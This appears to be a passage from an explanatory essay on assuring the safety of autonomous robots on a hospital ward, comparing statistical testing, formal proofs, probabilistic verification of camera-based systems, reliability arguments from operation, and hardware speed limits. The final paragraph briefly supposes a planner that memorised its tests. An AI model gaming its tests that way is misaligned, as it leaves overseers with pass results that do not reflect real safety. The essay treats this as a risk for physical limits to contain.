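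Proving some scenarios safe and sampling only the rest reduces the sampling error but not these two errors. This follows from a proof by He and colleagues, because scenarios without failures never contributed to the two errors. The researchers suggest several ways to estimate them, but call this a challenge for future research. Developers must also repeat the whole proof after each software update, according to the researchers, who know of no effective solution in practical use.

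The proposal is most convincing where the threshold is modest. The cited threshold for robots that handle goods is 1 failure in 10,000 items, and handling 30,000 items without a failure would support a claim to meet it. The cited threshold for aircraft is 1 failure in a billion flight hours, a limit that even small modelling errors would exceed.

Advocates of formal methods argue that testing can reveal faults but never show that none remain. Mitsch and colleagues propose a set of commands, proved safe, as a "safety net" under any controller. If the proof fails, the engineer slows the robot down or narrows its operating domain until the proof succeeds. Unlike a set of passed tests, a proof also lists its assumptions, many of which a runtime monitor can check.

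However, the guarantee is only as useful as the requirement. Passive safety allows a robot to stop in a doorway where a patient walks into it and falls. The hospital defines this as a harmful contact, but the proof is still correct. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stronger property, in which the robot leaves moving obstacles enough room to stop. This requires assuming how quickly those obstacles can brake, and nobody can supply a reliable figure for a patient with a walking frame.

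A formally checked requirement can also be very weak. Vázquez and colleagues kept excluding dangerous situations until their simulated ship met its requirements, one of which was that the chance of a near-collision within the next 50 situations must be below 95 percent. They deliberately simplified the example to demonstrate the method, but a reader who saw only the words "formal guarantee" might imagine something much stronger. The researchers also warn that a system may be unable to detect that it has left its operating domain.

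Every proof also depends on its model of the world. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure this dependence for robots that use cameras:

1. They record how often the vision system makes each kind of error, and put an interval around each frequency.
2. A model checker finds the lowest probability of safe operation that these intervals allow.
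3. They collect data in a new environment and calculate the probability that its error frequencies still lie within the intervals.

The result gives the assessor's confidence that the model still fits and a minimum probability that a run is safe if it does. For example, if she is 90 percent sure that the model fits, and a run is then safe with a probability of at least 95 percent, her overall confidence in a safe run is at least 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. Reporting this figure is more honest than reporting the 95 percent alone, but calculating it requires data from the new environment. The method has been tested on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill, neither of which closely resembles a hospital ward.

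**Claims from operation.** Reliability researchers would promise the least. Littlewood and Strigini accept that proofs are useful, but object that a proof applies to a formal description rather than the real product, and that a proof containing an error gives no information about the true failure rate. Machine-checked proofs have since weakened the second objection, but not the first. Littlewood and Strigini also think that developers who reach an extremely low failure rate will not know it until the product has been in use for a very long time.

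He and colleagues reply that real-world testing is slow, expensive and dangerous. The hospital would have to expose patients to the robots for 300,000 hours before it could make its claim. The claim would also depend on the old profile, so a new ward or a change in people's behaviour could invalidate it. Littlewood and Strigini agree that a reliability figure applies to only one environment, and say nobody knows how to convert it for another.

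They advise arranging the surroundings so that safety does not depend on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear power guidelines, which forbid assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower failure rate must have separate safety mechanisms. Bishop and colleagues similarly expect machines with limited tasks in protected places, such as an autonomous crane in a factory, to be easier to assess than cars on public roads.

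For the ward for elderly patients, the hospital could buy robots geared to go no faster than 0.25 metres per second on a level floor. At that speed a robot has about a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 0.8 metres per second. The limit holds for every command the software could send, including commands from a planner that had memorised its tests. Journeys would take about three times as long, and a patient with poor balance could still fall.
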